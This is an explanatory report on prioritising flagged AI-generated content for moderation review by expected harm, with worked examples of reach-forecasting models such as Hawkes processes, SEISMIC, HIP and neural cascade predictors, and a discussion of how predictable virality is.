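# Predicting which AI-generated content will cause harm at scale

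## Why rank flagged AI content by expected harm?

Content moderation means finding posts that break an online platform's rules and deciding whether to remove them, label them, show them to fewer people, or leave them alone. Software does most of the finding. Classifiers, programs that learn from past decisions, estimate the chance that each new post breaks a rule, and users also report posts. Both methods flag posts that may need a closer look. Some flagged posts contain synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text made or substantially altered with AI. A flagged synthetic video may be a harmless joke or a fabricated atrocity, and software often cannot tell which. Someone then has to look, and platforms employ far too few people to look at everything.

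*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that in December 2021 about 15,000 reviewers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, examined over 2 million items a day, while users shared billions. That is more than 130 decisions per reviewer per day, assuming every reviewer worked every day, and it still left roughly 999 of every 1,000 posts without human review. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) acknowledged that reviewers could not check everything.

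Those counts are now out of date, because Meta has since handed much of the work to language models. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report from June 2026 that AI tools already handle half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wants them to handle 90% by the end of the year. Heise online's account of the same story, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), applies the 90% figure only to certain types of content. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will keep making the most complex and consequential decisions.

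TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, and automated systems caught 178 million of them (Khusoko, 2026). TikTok found the other 6 million some other way, down from nearly 23 million the quarter before, based on figures in TechArena (2026). Edited and AI-generated media made up 1.8% of removals in late 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, or roughly 3 million videos in three months if that share holds worldwide. TikTok has labelled over 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated, IT-Online reports, so knowing that AI made a video is almost no help in deciding whether to check it.

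Even though AI can review everything at low cost, the order in which content is checked may still matter. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and then ran classifiers over them. No cut-off score caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many innocent ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the same problem. Newer models may do better, though part of the difficulty lies in the material, since human annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as hate. But the classifiers ranked the tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. Such classifiers are therefore more useful for putting the likeliest cases first for people to review than for making the final decision.

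### A few posts collect most of the views

Flagged items can be sorted by reach as well as by likelihood. Reach is the number of views an item gets, which differs from the size of its cascade, the chain of reposts that starts from one post. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a list of pairs, each giving a user and the time that user joined, so its size at any moment is the length of the list. On TikTok or the Chinese video app Kuaishou, an algorithm chooses what each person sees next, so a video can get an enormous number of views with hardly any reposts.

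Reach is very unevenly distributed. Views follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but make up a large part of the total. Wealth has a similar distribution, so one billionaire walking into a stadium can have more money than everyone already there combined. Most everyday quantities, such as height, cluster around an average instead, and the tallest person in the stadium adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height.

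*Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counted the views that 248 million videos, uploaded to Kuaishou over two weeks in the summer of 2024, each gained in their first seven days. The top 0.1% of videos took 58.8% of all views, while the bottom 80% took 1.6%. An average video in the top group therefore had about 29,000 times as many views as an average video in the bottom group, and the true gap is wider because the dataset leaves out videos that nobody watched. The pattern is similar on TikTok, where *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Schirmer and colleagues, 2025) found a mean of about 2,500 views per post in data from April 2024, while the most common value was about 100.

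Many heavy tails follow a power law with exponent α, in which the share of posts that reach at least size x is proportional to x^−(α−1). Zhou and colleagues fitted α ≈ 2.04 to posts on the Chinese network Weibo with a popularity of 45 or more. At that value, posts that reach ten times the size are only about eleven times as rare. Posts with 1,000 to 10,000 reposts therefore account for about nine-tenths as many reposts in total as posts with 100 to 1,000, even though there are far fewer of them.

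If views of flagged items are as concentrated as views of Kuaishou's videos, a reviewer with time for one item in a thousand would cover about 0.1% of the views by choosing at random, but 58.8% by choosing the most-viewed items. Flagged items may well be distributed differently. Forecasts are of interest because nobody knows which items will be the most viewed until the views have happened, and by then removal achieves little.

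### A queue of three

Reach alone would send reviewers to whatever is popular, including popular things that do no harm. The usual remedy is to weigh reach by two other quantities. One is the probability that the item is harmful at all. The other is severity, the harm that somebody assigns to one exposure to the item, or to its existence. Multiplied together they give the item's expected harm:

expected harm = probability that the item is harmful × predicted future reach × severity

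The formula should include only future reach, because a reviewer cannot undo past views. A video with ten million views scores zero if it is expected to get no more.

A hypothetical queue holds three flagged items. The first to arrive is a comic clip whose maker failed to label it as AI-generated. The second is a fake video of a battle, and the third is an AI-made sexual image of a private person, which is circulating in a small group.

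| Item, in order of arrival | Probability | Future views | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled AI joke | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 |
| Fake war video | 0.5 | 200,000 | 2 | 200,000 |
| Intimate fake of a private person | 0.8 | 40 | 500 | 16,000 |

A reviewer who works first come, first served opens the joke first. If there is time for only one item, this prevents at most 900 of the 216,900 units of expected harm in the queue, or 0.4%. Opening the item with the highest score, the war video, prevents up to 92%. With time for two items, first come, first served prevents up to 92.6% and ranking up to 99.6%. With time for all three, the order makes no difference, at least if nothing spreads in the meantime. The case for ranking therefore depends on the queue being too long to finish. Some of the volunteer moderators in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a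 study of how Reddit communities handle their queues, review items in the order shown because they mean to clear them all, which is sensible for a small community. Large platforms never finish their queues. Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, and Meta (2024) says too much of that time went to minor or clearly innocent posts.

Sorting by certainty does no better here than sorting by arrival. It puts the joke first again, at 0.9, and the war video last.

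The severity weights in the table are chosen, not measured, and they treat one view of the intimate fake as 250 times as bad as one view of the war video. If the intimate fake's severity were 10,000, it would score 320,000 and go to the top. At 6,250 it would tie with the war video, and at 20 it would score 640 and drop below the joke. Leaving severity out is also a choice. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), which has two authors who work at Meta, aims to minimise the probability of a violation times the views, with no severity term. On that measure the war video scores 100,000, the joke 900 and the intimate fake 32, so a private person whose abuser has forty followers would wait behind mislabelled jokes with many more views.

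Severity can measure the harm from each view or from the content's existence. For the person in the intimate fake, much of the injury may come from the image existing at all, whether forty people see it or four. With a per-view severity, cutting the forecast from forty views to four cuts the score from 16,000 to 1,600. If the harm comes from the image's existence, the score should not change. Meta's ranking score, integrity value, adds a constant to the predicted views so that severe items with tiny audiences still receive some weight.

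The Twitter audit shows how far a real platform can stray from this kind of ordering. When Tonneau and colleagues checked their tweets again after five months, only about 20% of the hateful ones were gone. Tweets were no more likely to disappear if they contained violent rather than other hate, or if they drew more early engagement. The team then simulated reviewers taking tweets in order of a score that combined predicted hatefulness with engagement in the first ten minutes. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, this prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. The simulation assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so the real figure could be higher. Even so, ranking can only partly make up for a small staff, and the benefits were very uneven. English, French and German users gained a fair amount, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese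 users gained almost nothing.

### Three forecasts, and who can make them

The formula requires three forecasts, which depend on different knowledge. The company that built the AI tool and the platform where the content appears each have part of that knowledge.

Whether an item is harmful depends on both what it is and how someone uses it. A developer that runs an image or video generator sees the prompt and the output, and often the user's earlier requests. A prompt that asks for a named classmate without clothes shows that the picture is meant to depict a real person, which may not be clear from the picture alone. But the developer usually can't see what happens to the file once the user saves it, and the same battle scene can be a film student's exercise or, with a different caption, fake news. The platform sees the caption, the account and the complaints, but not normally the prompt.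 It may learn that AI made the file, but not why. TikTok, for example, reads Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata. Platforms also tend to estimate the chance that a post breaks a written rule, which is slightly different from estimating harm. An unlabelled AI-made joke can be very likely to break a rule and still do little harm.

Platforms can predict reach much better than developers can. A platform sees views and reposts as they arrive, so it can make an early-signal prediction, a forecast based on the first part of the spread. Meta, for instance, predicts an item's future views from how similar content by similar users gathered views in the past, and updates the prediction as the item spreads. A developer can only make an ex-ante prediction, a forecast made before the spread begins, and it predicts poorly because it doesn't know who will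 post the file, when, or to how many followers. But a platform doesn't see all of the spread either. When a clip moves from TikTok into private WhatsApp groups, TikTok can't count the views there.

Multiplying separate forecasts can also mislead, because an item's reach may depend on whether it is harmful. Suppose the war video would reach 390,000 people if it were genuine, because news channels would pick it up, but only 10,000 if it were fake, because viewers would soon spot the flaws. With even odds, the average forecast is 200,000 views. But the video causes harm only if it is fake, so the correct score is 0.5 × 10,000 × 2 = 10,000, and the intimate fake should rank first. The formula should use the reach an item would have if it were harmful, which a model trained on ordinary posts may overestimate or underestimate.

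Severity is the forecast for which neither company has much evidence. According to Avadhanula and colleagues, Meta assigns each type of violation a fixed severity number. Two intimate fakes of the same type therefore get the same number, even if strangers soon forget one and the other reaches the victim's employer. Meta learns an item's type only when a reviewer opens it. The victim knows what harm followed, and perhaps the police or a doctor do too, but little of this information reaches the people who set the numbers.

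## How do diffusion models forecast the spread of a post?

Of the three numbers that go into expected harm, future reach has by far the largest forecasting literature. Diffusion models are formulas or programs that use what is known about a post at a given moment to predict how many more views or reposts it will get. Some model how a post spreads from person to person, where each person who sees it may pass it on. Others leave out this process and learn from thousands of old posts which early signs tend to come before a large audience.

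| Family | What it needs | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Branching model | How many new people each repost reaches, and the chance that one of them reposts | Expected final number of reposts |
| Hawkes process | Times of the views or reposts so far, or daily totals | Expected further views or reposts, in all or by a chosen time |
| Feature-based regression | Many finished posts with their traits and outcomes | Views or reposts at one fixed time |
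| Neural cascade model | Thousands of finished cascades, with users and times, sometimes text and images | Further reposts by one fixed time |

### Counting generations of reposts

The simplest mechanism comes from the study of epidemics. Suppose each repost shows a post to 100 new people, and each of them has a 0.5% chance of reposting it. The branching factor, the average number of further reposts that one repost directly triggers, is then 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. Forty new reposts lead to 20 more, then 10, then 5, and the total number of further reposts approaches 40. Multiplying the first 20 by 1/(1 − 0.5) gives the same answer.

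At a branching factor of 1 or more, each generation is at least as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit. But real cascades stop because people lose interest or there are no new people left to reach, so a post's branching factor can stay above 1 only for a while.

This arithmetic gives everyone the same chance of reposting, whatever their friends have done. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) tested simplifications of this kind on simulated social networks where each user was a large language model (LLM). Each agent decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. Models that ignored how many accounts an agent followed mispredicted the cascades, even if they accounted for the fraction of those accounts that had shared the post. The errors were larger on networks where some accounts had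 far more connections than others. Standard cascade theory predicted the full simulations once the researchers had measured a single agent's response in its social context, though human users may respond differently.

Counting generations also leaves out time, and a reviewer needs to know whether the next 40,000 views will come tonight or over a month.

### The Hawkes forecast, step by step

A Hawkes process also models when views happen. Seismologists used it early on for earthquakes, where each shock raises the chance of further shocks for a while. For a post, λ is the rate of views per hour. Each view raises λ a little, and the increase then fades. If the fading is exponential, the increase shrinks by the same proportion every hour, and the decay rate β sets how fast.

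Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2022), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, a paper from Meta, derive a forecast from this model. Their proof uses heavier machinery, but a short argument reaches the same formula:

1. If no new views came, the rate would fall by β × λ per hour.
2. New views do come, at λ per hour. If μ is the branching factor, now counted in views, each view raises the rate by β × μ on average. Together they add β × μ × λ per hour.
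3. The expected rate therefore falls by β × (1 − μ) × λ per hour. Write a for β × (1 − μ).
4. A quantity that falls in proportion to itself decays exponentially, so the expected rate at a later time u is λ(s) × e^(−a(u−s)), where s is the present. Adding up that rate from s to t gives the forecast:

expected further views between s and t = (λ(s) / a) × (1 − e^(−a(t−s)))

If a post is getting 1,000 views an hour, with a decay rate of 0.5 per hour and a branching factor of 0.8, its expected view rate falls at a = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 per hour. The post should get 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 further views, about 9,090 of them in the next 24 hours. Counting generations gives the same total. The views so far should directly trigger 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000 more, and including the views that those trigger in turn multiplies this by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, giving 10,000. The other 8,000 views, four-fifths of the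 forecast, would be triggered by views that have not happened yet.

This is also why a post can keep spreading after its early viewers lose interest. Half of the direct responses to a view arrive within its half-life of ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 hours. The first half of the 10,000 views takes ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 hours, because each new view prompts responses of its own.

The next table keeps the rate at 1,000 and the decay rate at 0.5 and changes only the branching factor.

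| Branching factor | a | Next hour | Next 24 hours | In all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 880 | 3,990 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 950 | 9,090 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 980 | 13,980 | 20,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 990 | 18,050 | 40,000 |

Raising the branching factor from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the predicted total spread. Overestimating it by 0.05 adds 7% to the total if the true value is 0.2 and 100% if it is 0.9. Small errors therefore matter most for the most viral posts, which reviewers most want to find. They barely change the forecast for the next hour, because almost all of that forecast comes from the current rate of spread, which the platform can measure directly. How far ahead the platform needs to forecast depends on how long the post would otherwise stay up.

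### Regression on features, and Meta's combination

Feature-based regression forecasts a post's spread without modeling how reposts lead to more reposts. The simplest version multiplies the reposts so far by a number that depends only on the post's age. Richer versions add traits of the post, its author and its early audience. These versions can make a prediction before a post has any views, when there is no data to fit a Hawkes process to. However, a regression model built to forecast the next 24 hours can't forecast the next three hours.

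Haimovich and colleagues combine the two. Fitting β and μ separately for every post is expensive, and the formula doesn't need them separately. It needs a, plus a forecast for one reference horizon, such as a day. The forecast for any other horizon follows by rescaling:

views in the next h hours = views in the next 24 hours × (1 − e^(−ah)) / (1 − e^(−24a))

With a = 0.1 and 9,090 views expected in a day, the next six hours should bring about 4,510. Two regressions estimate these inputs, both using gradient-boosted decision trees, which are long series of small yes-or-no trees in which each corrects the errors of those before. In the model, a is about 1 divided by the average age of a post when its views arrive, so the team used old posts to calculate training examples for a. If an old post's views came ten hours after posting on average, its a was about 0.1.

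The team followed two sets of public posts from Facebook pages, which are the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public entities, for up to two months per post. One set held 200,000 random posts from a week in November 2019. The other held 100,000 posts from October 2020 that moderators had reviewed and found within the rules, and which together had hundreds of billions of views.

On the second set, the Meta model's median error in forecasting a post's final popularity was 56.5%, against 69.8% for a version of SEISMIC, an earlier Hawkes-type model, adapted to Facebook. Its rank correlation was 0.82 against 0.77, which means it put about 91% of pairs of posts in the right order and the SEISMIC version about 88%. Ranking a queue depends on the order, so the rank correlation is more relevant than the median error, and it looks much better. Another baseline, the reinforced Poisson process,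 in which the rate of new views grows with the number of views so far, had a median error of 410% on a small subset and took minutes for each popular post.

On the random posts, for horizons longer than a day, the Meta model did as well as ordinary regressions that were each trained for a single horizon. Its median error was 7% lower than that of a single regression that took the horizon as an input.

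These results provide little evidence about flagged content that really is harmful, because every post in the set that produced the headline figures had passed review. A fake that breaks the rules may spread differently.

Early views on the post itself accounted for 53% of the feature importance in forecasting the view count at the reference horizon. For *a*, the traits of the page and the views on its other posts accounted for 32% each. Properties of the content accounted for 1% to 2%, but the test included only basic ones, such as the type of media, the language and the number of people mentioned, and did not cover what a video showed.

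Haimovich and colleagues made low compute a design requirement because a platform has to forecast the spread of huge numbers of posts and update each forecast as the post spreads. The SEISMIC version processes a post's full reshare history for every forecast, and the compute it needed varied 4,000-fold between posts with a handful of events and posts with millions. The most viral posts would take the most compute to score, and they also need new scores most often. The Meta model summarizes the past in a few running counts, so every forecast takes the same amount of computation.

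Forecasting for any horizon also helps with moderation. When a platform removes a post, nobody finds out its final size, so a model that learns from final sizes can't use it. A model with a flexible horizon can still train on the post's views up to its removal, which matters because removed posts are the ones moderators have most reason to learn from.

### Slower decay: SEISMIC and HIP

Modelers use exponential decay partly because it is convenient. Many researchers instead model people's reactions with a power law, in which the response fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

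*SEISMIC* (Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2015) forecasts a post's total reshares from the time of each reshare and the number of followers of each person who reshared. Suppose a post has 200 reshares, and the followers of everyone who has posted it add up to 150,000. Based on typical reaction times, the model estimates that 100,000 of those followers have already had their chance to respond. The probability of resharing is then 200 / 100,000, or 0.2%, so the other 50,000 followers should produce 100 more reshares. If each new resharer brings 250 new followers on average, each reshare leads directly to 0.002 × 250 = 0.5 more (the branching factor), so the 100 grow to 200 and the forecast is 400 in total. The real algorithm gives recent reshares more weight and then scales down the predicted growth, to 80% for a ten-minute-old post and 33% for a six-hour-old one, because interest in a post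 fades.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the reaction times from 15 tweets by people with very large followings. The response rate was flat for five minutes and then fell as a power law. On their fitted curve, half of the direct responses arrive within about 36 minutes, but a fifth arrive after more than a day and an eighth after more than a week. If responses decayed exponentially with the same half-life, almost none would arrive after the first day.

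SEISMIC was tested on tweets with at least 50 retweets, drawn from a full month of Twitter data in late 2011 that contained over 3.2 billion tweets and retweets. Its median error in forecasting a tweet's final retweet count was 25% ten minutes after posting and 15% after an hour. At ten minutes, its list of 500 likely hits contained 78 of the 100 tweets that were eventually retweeted most. That is impressive so early, though the 50-retweet minimum had already excluded most tweets, which spread little. SEISMIC gives no usable forecast while a post's branching factor is 1 or more, because the expected total is infinite, but a moderator could treat that as a warning.

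The Hawkes intensity process (HIP) models popularity when data on individual events isn't available. In *Expecting to be HIP*, Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues (2017) fitted a power-law Hawkes model to YouTube videos' daily view totals, with outside promotion, such as tweets linking to the video, as a second input. The model calculates each day's expected views by multiplying that day's promotion by the video's sensitivity to promotion, then adding the effect of all earlier days' views, which fades over time. The team fitted the model to the first 90 days of data for 13,738 videos and forecast the next 30 days. The forecasts missed a video's popularity ranking by 5.0 percentile points on average, compared with 6.9 for a linear regression using the same information.

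The test gave the model the actual number of shares in those 30 days, which a forecaster would not have. One video, about a brain disorder, had 15,687 views after 90 days. It then received 229 shares and gained 2.42 million views in a month. HIP had marked it as a video that would take off if promoted, but could not predict the promotion. The fit also implied that one unit of outside attention would eventually produce about 7 × 10^72 views, because the branching factor was above 1 and the total was summed over 10,000 days.

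The right form of decay may depend on which events are being modeled. When Haimovich and colleagues plotted new views of Facebook posts by age, the curve over several days was close to exponential, with daily ups and downs, and did not fit a power law. Zhao and colleagues had instead measured the delay between a tweet and its retweets. Exponential decay also makes the math simpler, because the current rate is all the forecast needs from the past. For other kinds of decay, the Meta team could prove only a lower and an upper limit on the forecast for a finite horizon, and at a branching factor of 0.8 the upper limit is five times the lower.

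### Neural networks and language models

A neural cascade model takes the list of reposts so far, with users and times, and often a map of who reposted from whom. It compresses this input into a list of numbers and computes a forecast from them. DeepHawkes, an early example from 2017, keeps the Hawkes idea that influence fades but learns from data how it fades. Researchers usually score these models by mean squared logarithmic error, the average squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual numbers of reposts. Taking logarithms keeps a few very large cascades from dominating the score. With base-2 logarithms, a score of 1 corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of two, and a score of 4 to a factor of four.

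*AutoCas* (Zheng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing LLM to forecast a post's spread. It divides the early spread into time slices, turns each slice into a vector that describes who has joined, and feeds the sequence to the LLM, which predicts the next slice much as it would predict the next word. The only text the LLM receives is timestamps, not the post itself. Given the first hour of each post's spread on Weibo, the best version scored 0.624 (lower is better), against 2.178 for CasDO, the best of 15 older methods. Larger language models generally did better.

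An improvement of 71% is suspiciously large, and later tests have not reproduced it. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AutoCas and CasDO on two other datasets, and AutoCas did worse than CasDO in all four settings. On Twitter posts after one hour, AutoCas scored 1.456, no better than the 1.454 of a plain neural network using hand-picked features.

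One possible reason is that Zheng and colleagues assigned cascades to training and testing at random, so posts from the same days landed in both sets. A model can then learn traces of a news event in training and be tested on the same event, which can't happen in real forecasting. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared random splits with splits by time. On citations of physics papers, which researchers often use as a stand-in for reposts, the errors of seven models were 38% to 151% higher when all the test data came after the training period. CasFlow ranked first under the random split, but the team's own small model, CasTemp, ranked first under the split by time.

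Part of that rise may come from a change in the task, because under the split by time the models start to track items at any age instead of from when they are posted. The same model also performed best under both splits on Twitter and Weibo data. Still, CasDO, which AutoCas had clearly beaten, came last on three of the four datasets in the split by time.

Peng and colleagues also used their fourth dataset, which follows product promotions on the Chinese shopping site Taobao from promoter to promoter, to forecast the resulting purchases. Replacing the predicted spread with the true spread only reduced the error in forecasting purchases from 1.96 to 1.86, so most of the remaining uncertainty was about whether people would act on the promotions that reached them.

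Zhu and colleagues' model, TFM4POP, scored best in all four settings. Its core is a tabular foundation model, a network trained on millions of artificial tables that can fill in the missing column of a new one. Each row describes one cascade, with columns for the author's profile, the early reposts, the images and the text. The table also includes an assessment of the post's potential, which an LLM, Qwen3-Max, writes first. It covers the author's influence, the appeal of the content, the timing and the quality of the early resharers.

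TFM4POP improved on the best older method by 2% to 13%. If the scores use the same base-2 logarithms as the training, its predictions on Twitter after one hour are typically off by a factor of 2.2, compared with 2.3 for the plain network. On Weibo posts about trending events after half an hour, the factors are 3.2 and 3.9. Replacing the LLM's assessment with the post's raw text raised the error on the Weibo posts by only 2.4%, while removing the tabular model raised it by 71%.

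Other tests of language models had similar results. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) added LLM reasoning about topic, audience and posting time to ordinary regressions that predict the popularity of hashtags. GPT-4o and o3-mini improved the forecasts substantially, while the much smaller Llama3-8B gave little benefit. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had LLMs directly forecast the growth of discussion threads on Bluesky and Reddit. Showing them examples or fine-tuning them helped, but they remained less accurate than a specialised network that combines the content with the tree of replies. Stronger LLMs may close the gap, because most models with published scores date from 2025 or earlier.

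In the same benchmark, the median Bluesky thread that later grew still contained only the original post two minutes after posting, so forecasts made that early have little data to use.

### What recommendation feeds change

Models that follow reposts assume that people see a post because someone they follow shared it. In a recommendation feed, a ranking algorithm decides much of what people see. *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents a diffusion model in which exposure comes partly from the follower network and partly from a recommender, with one parameter setting the mix. The study fits that parameter to yearly changes in what Twitter users shared around 2016, when Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking. It is about the variety of topics people share, but the same mix also affects forecasts of a post's reach.

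In the earlier example, a post had 1,000 views an hour, a decay rate of 0.5 and a branching factor of 0.8. Suppose reposts contribute 0.2 of that branching factor, and the algorithm contributes the other 0.6 by showing the post to more people each time somebody watches it. A model that follows only reposts would use a branching factor of 0.2 and forecast 2,500 further views instead of 10,000. If the platform then adjusts its ranking so that the algorithm contributes 0.4, the true total falls to 5,000, although neither the post nor its audience has changed. The branching factor on such a platform therefore depends partly on how the platform ranks posts.

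Models that count views handle feed ranking better than models that count reposts, because they include views from every source. The current rate of views therefore already reflects the feed's influence. But the Meta model learns the parameter a from old posts, so a change in ranking makes its estimate outdated until the model is retrained. SEISMIC has a deeper problem because it uses follower counts to measure how many people a post has reached, even though ranking affects which followers see it. Its median error was 15% after an hour on Twitter in 2011, while the adapted version missed by 70% on Facebook in 2020. The two tests differ in many ways, including which posts they cover and when the forecasts were due, so the gap can't all be attributed to ranking.

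A feed that ranks posts by popularity also strengthens early leads. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) contrasts newest-first feeds, where new posts quickly push out old ones, with most-reshared-first feeds, where a post with an early lead keeps it. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulated six ranking strategies and found that ranking by popularity across the whole platform generally reinforced early leads the most. Restricting the ranking to accounts the user follows could weaken the effect, as could a longer feed, which spreads views over more posts.

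A Hawkes process already models popularity feeding on itself, so it can partly account for feed ranking. But its formula adds each view's effect on future views independently of the others. A feed has a limited number of top places, so a post may gain almost nothing from another hundred views until it overtakes a rival, and then gain a great deal. The rival's strength depends on what else people posted that hour.

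Small chance differences early on can grow into large ones. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, describes a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts had groups of people choose songs from a list. Ordering the list by downloads made the hits bigger and harder to predict than ordering it randomly.

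## How predictable is virality?

Published answers range from "barely" to "almost perfectly", and much of the difference comes from when researchers make their forecasts. An ex-ante prediction uses only what is known before a post spreads, such as what it shows, who is posting it and how that person's earlier posts did. An early-signal prediction also uses the first views and reposts. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) calls this "peeking" and compares it to forecasting a film's total box office after its opening weekend. The later forecast is much more accurate and can help a distributor adjust the marketing, but it comes too late to help a studio decide which film to make. Similarly, a platform can use the views it is already counting, but an AI developer has to make its prediction before the content spreads.

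### Forecasts made before a post spreads

*Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) tracked 74 million posts of links by 1.6 million Twitter users over two months in 2009. Almost none of the links spread. The average cascade had 1.14 users, including the person who started it, and the median had one. The team used each user's record in the first month to predict the average size of that user's cascades in the second. They used a regression tree, which sorts users into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one value for each group.

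Of the many traits available, the tree used only two: the number of followers, and how often the user's direct followers had reposted the user's links. Users in the top group had more than about 1,870 followers and an average of more than 6.2 such reposts. The tree predicted that their links would get 8.7 reposts each.

Researchers often score forecasts by R², the share of variance explained. It compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the overall average every time. A model no better than that guess scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The tree scored 0.34, so it left about two-thirds of the variation between users unexplained. But when the team compared each group's average prediction with its average outcome, R² was 0.98. The model was almost perfectly calibrated but often wrong about individual users. Most large cascades came from users with many followers and past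 successes, but most such users didn't have large cascades.

Bakshy and colleagues also paid people to rate the content of 1,000 links, chosen so that large cascades were well represented, and got usable ratings for 795. Links that raters found interesting, or that made them feel good, spread further on average. But adding the ratings didn't improve the model, because many interesting links didn't spread.

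Martin and colleagues tried again with far more data: 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to popular English-language sites. They trained on the first three weeks and tested on the last. Information about the link gave an R² below 0.05, even when it included how often people had already retweeted that link. Basic information about the user, such as follower count, gave almost 0.2. Adding the user's average number of past retweets raised R² to 0.42, and to 0.48 on the 183 million tweets for which every feature was available. That average alone predicted almost as well as all the features together.

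These results are bad news for AI developers, because the content they can see was the least useful information for predicting virality. Even a platform has little information to use if somebody opens a new account to post a fake, because the account has no past retweets.

### Skill and luck

A model that explains half of the variance may be missing information, or there may be no more information to find. Martin and colleagues separate the two with a simple equation, s = f(q) + ε. Here s is a post's success and q is its "skill", a broad term for everything stable that affects the outcome, such as the appeal of the content or the poster's audience. The remainder, ε, is luck. If a forecaster knew every post's skill exactly, the only errors left would come from luck, so

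R² = 1 − (average variance among posts of equal skill / variance among all posts)

This is the highest R² that any forecast could reach.

Suppose half of all posts come from an account that averages 10 reposts and half from one that averages 30. Each average is 10 away from the overall average of 20, so the difference between accounts contributes a variance of 100. If luck adds a variance of 300 among each account's posts, the total is 400. A forecaster who knows both averages exactly then explains 100/400 of the variance, an R² of 0.25. But if the forecaster predicts the average of 100 posts from each account, the variance due to luck shrinks to 3, and R² rises to 100/103, or 0.97. The gap between 0.34 and 0.98 on Twitter could arise in the same way.

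Martin and colleagues explored how high the ceiling on predictability might be by simulating 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, built to resemble Twitter. Each post had a fixed branching factor, and the forecaster knew both its exact value and who had posted first. When every post had the same branching factor, set to produce cascades of about the size seen on Twitter, the ceiling was 0.93.

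The ceiling on R² fell quickly when posts differed in how contagious they were. With an average branching factor of 0.2 that varied by 15% between posts, the ceiling was 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each post's true value. This is probably because more contagious posts produce larger and more erratic cascades. Errors in the forecaster's estimates had a similar effect. When the true value was 0.3 for every post, an estimate that was typically off by 20% (between 0.24 and 0.36) gave an R² of 0.8. With a typical error of 30%, R² dropped below 0.6.

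Real forecasters face both problems at once, so 0.48 may not be far below what is achievable. That conclusion depends on a simulation that leaves out recommendation feeds and gives everyone who sees a post the same chance of passing it on. Ormerod and Evans (2010), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, used a different mechanism, in which people adopt something once enough of their contacts have. With limited information about the people near the starting points, they explained between 32% and 46% of the variance in cascade size on average, depending on the type of network. Cascade size depended on how many of the starters' contacts were easily persuaded, which a platform would struggle to measure, and hardly ever on how many contacts the starters had.

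A real post spreads only once, so nobody can see how differently things might have gone. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running eight copies of the same market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers assigned participants at random. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

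The team measured each song's quality by the choices of people who saw no download counts. Better songs did better on average, and the best never did very badly, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share of downloads differed more between two groups that saw download counts than between random halves of the group that chose independently, and the best songs' shares varied most. More information about the songs or the listeners wouldn't have helped predict these differences, because the songs were the same in every group and the listeners were interchangeable. A list of 48 songs is far simpler than a social media feed, though the team expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets.

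### Forecasts made after the first reposts

Social influence makes hits hard to predict in advance, but it also makes an early lead informative. Ormerod and Evans cite a reanalysis of the music data by Colbaugh and colleagues, which found that influence can make outcomes more predictable very early in the process. An early lead can help even when it is fake. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a similar experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers secretly inverted the songs' popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Buying the first few thousand shares of a fake video may help it spread in the same way.

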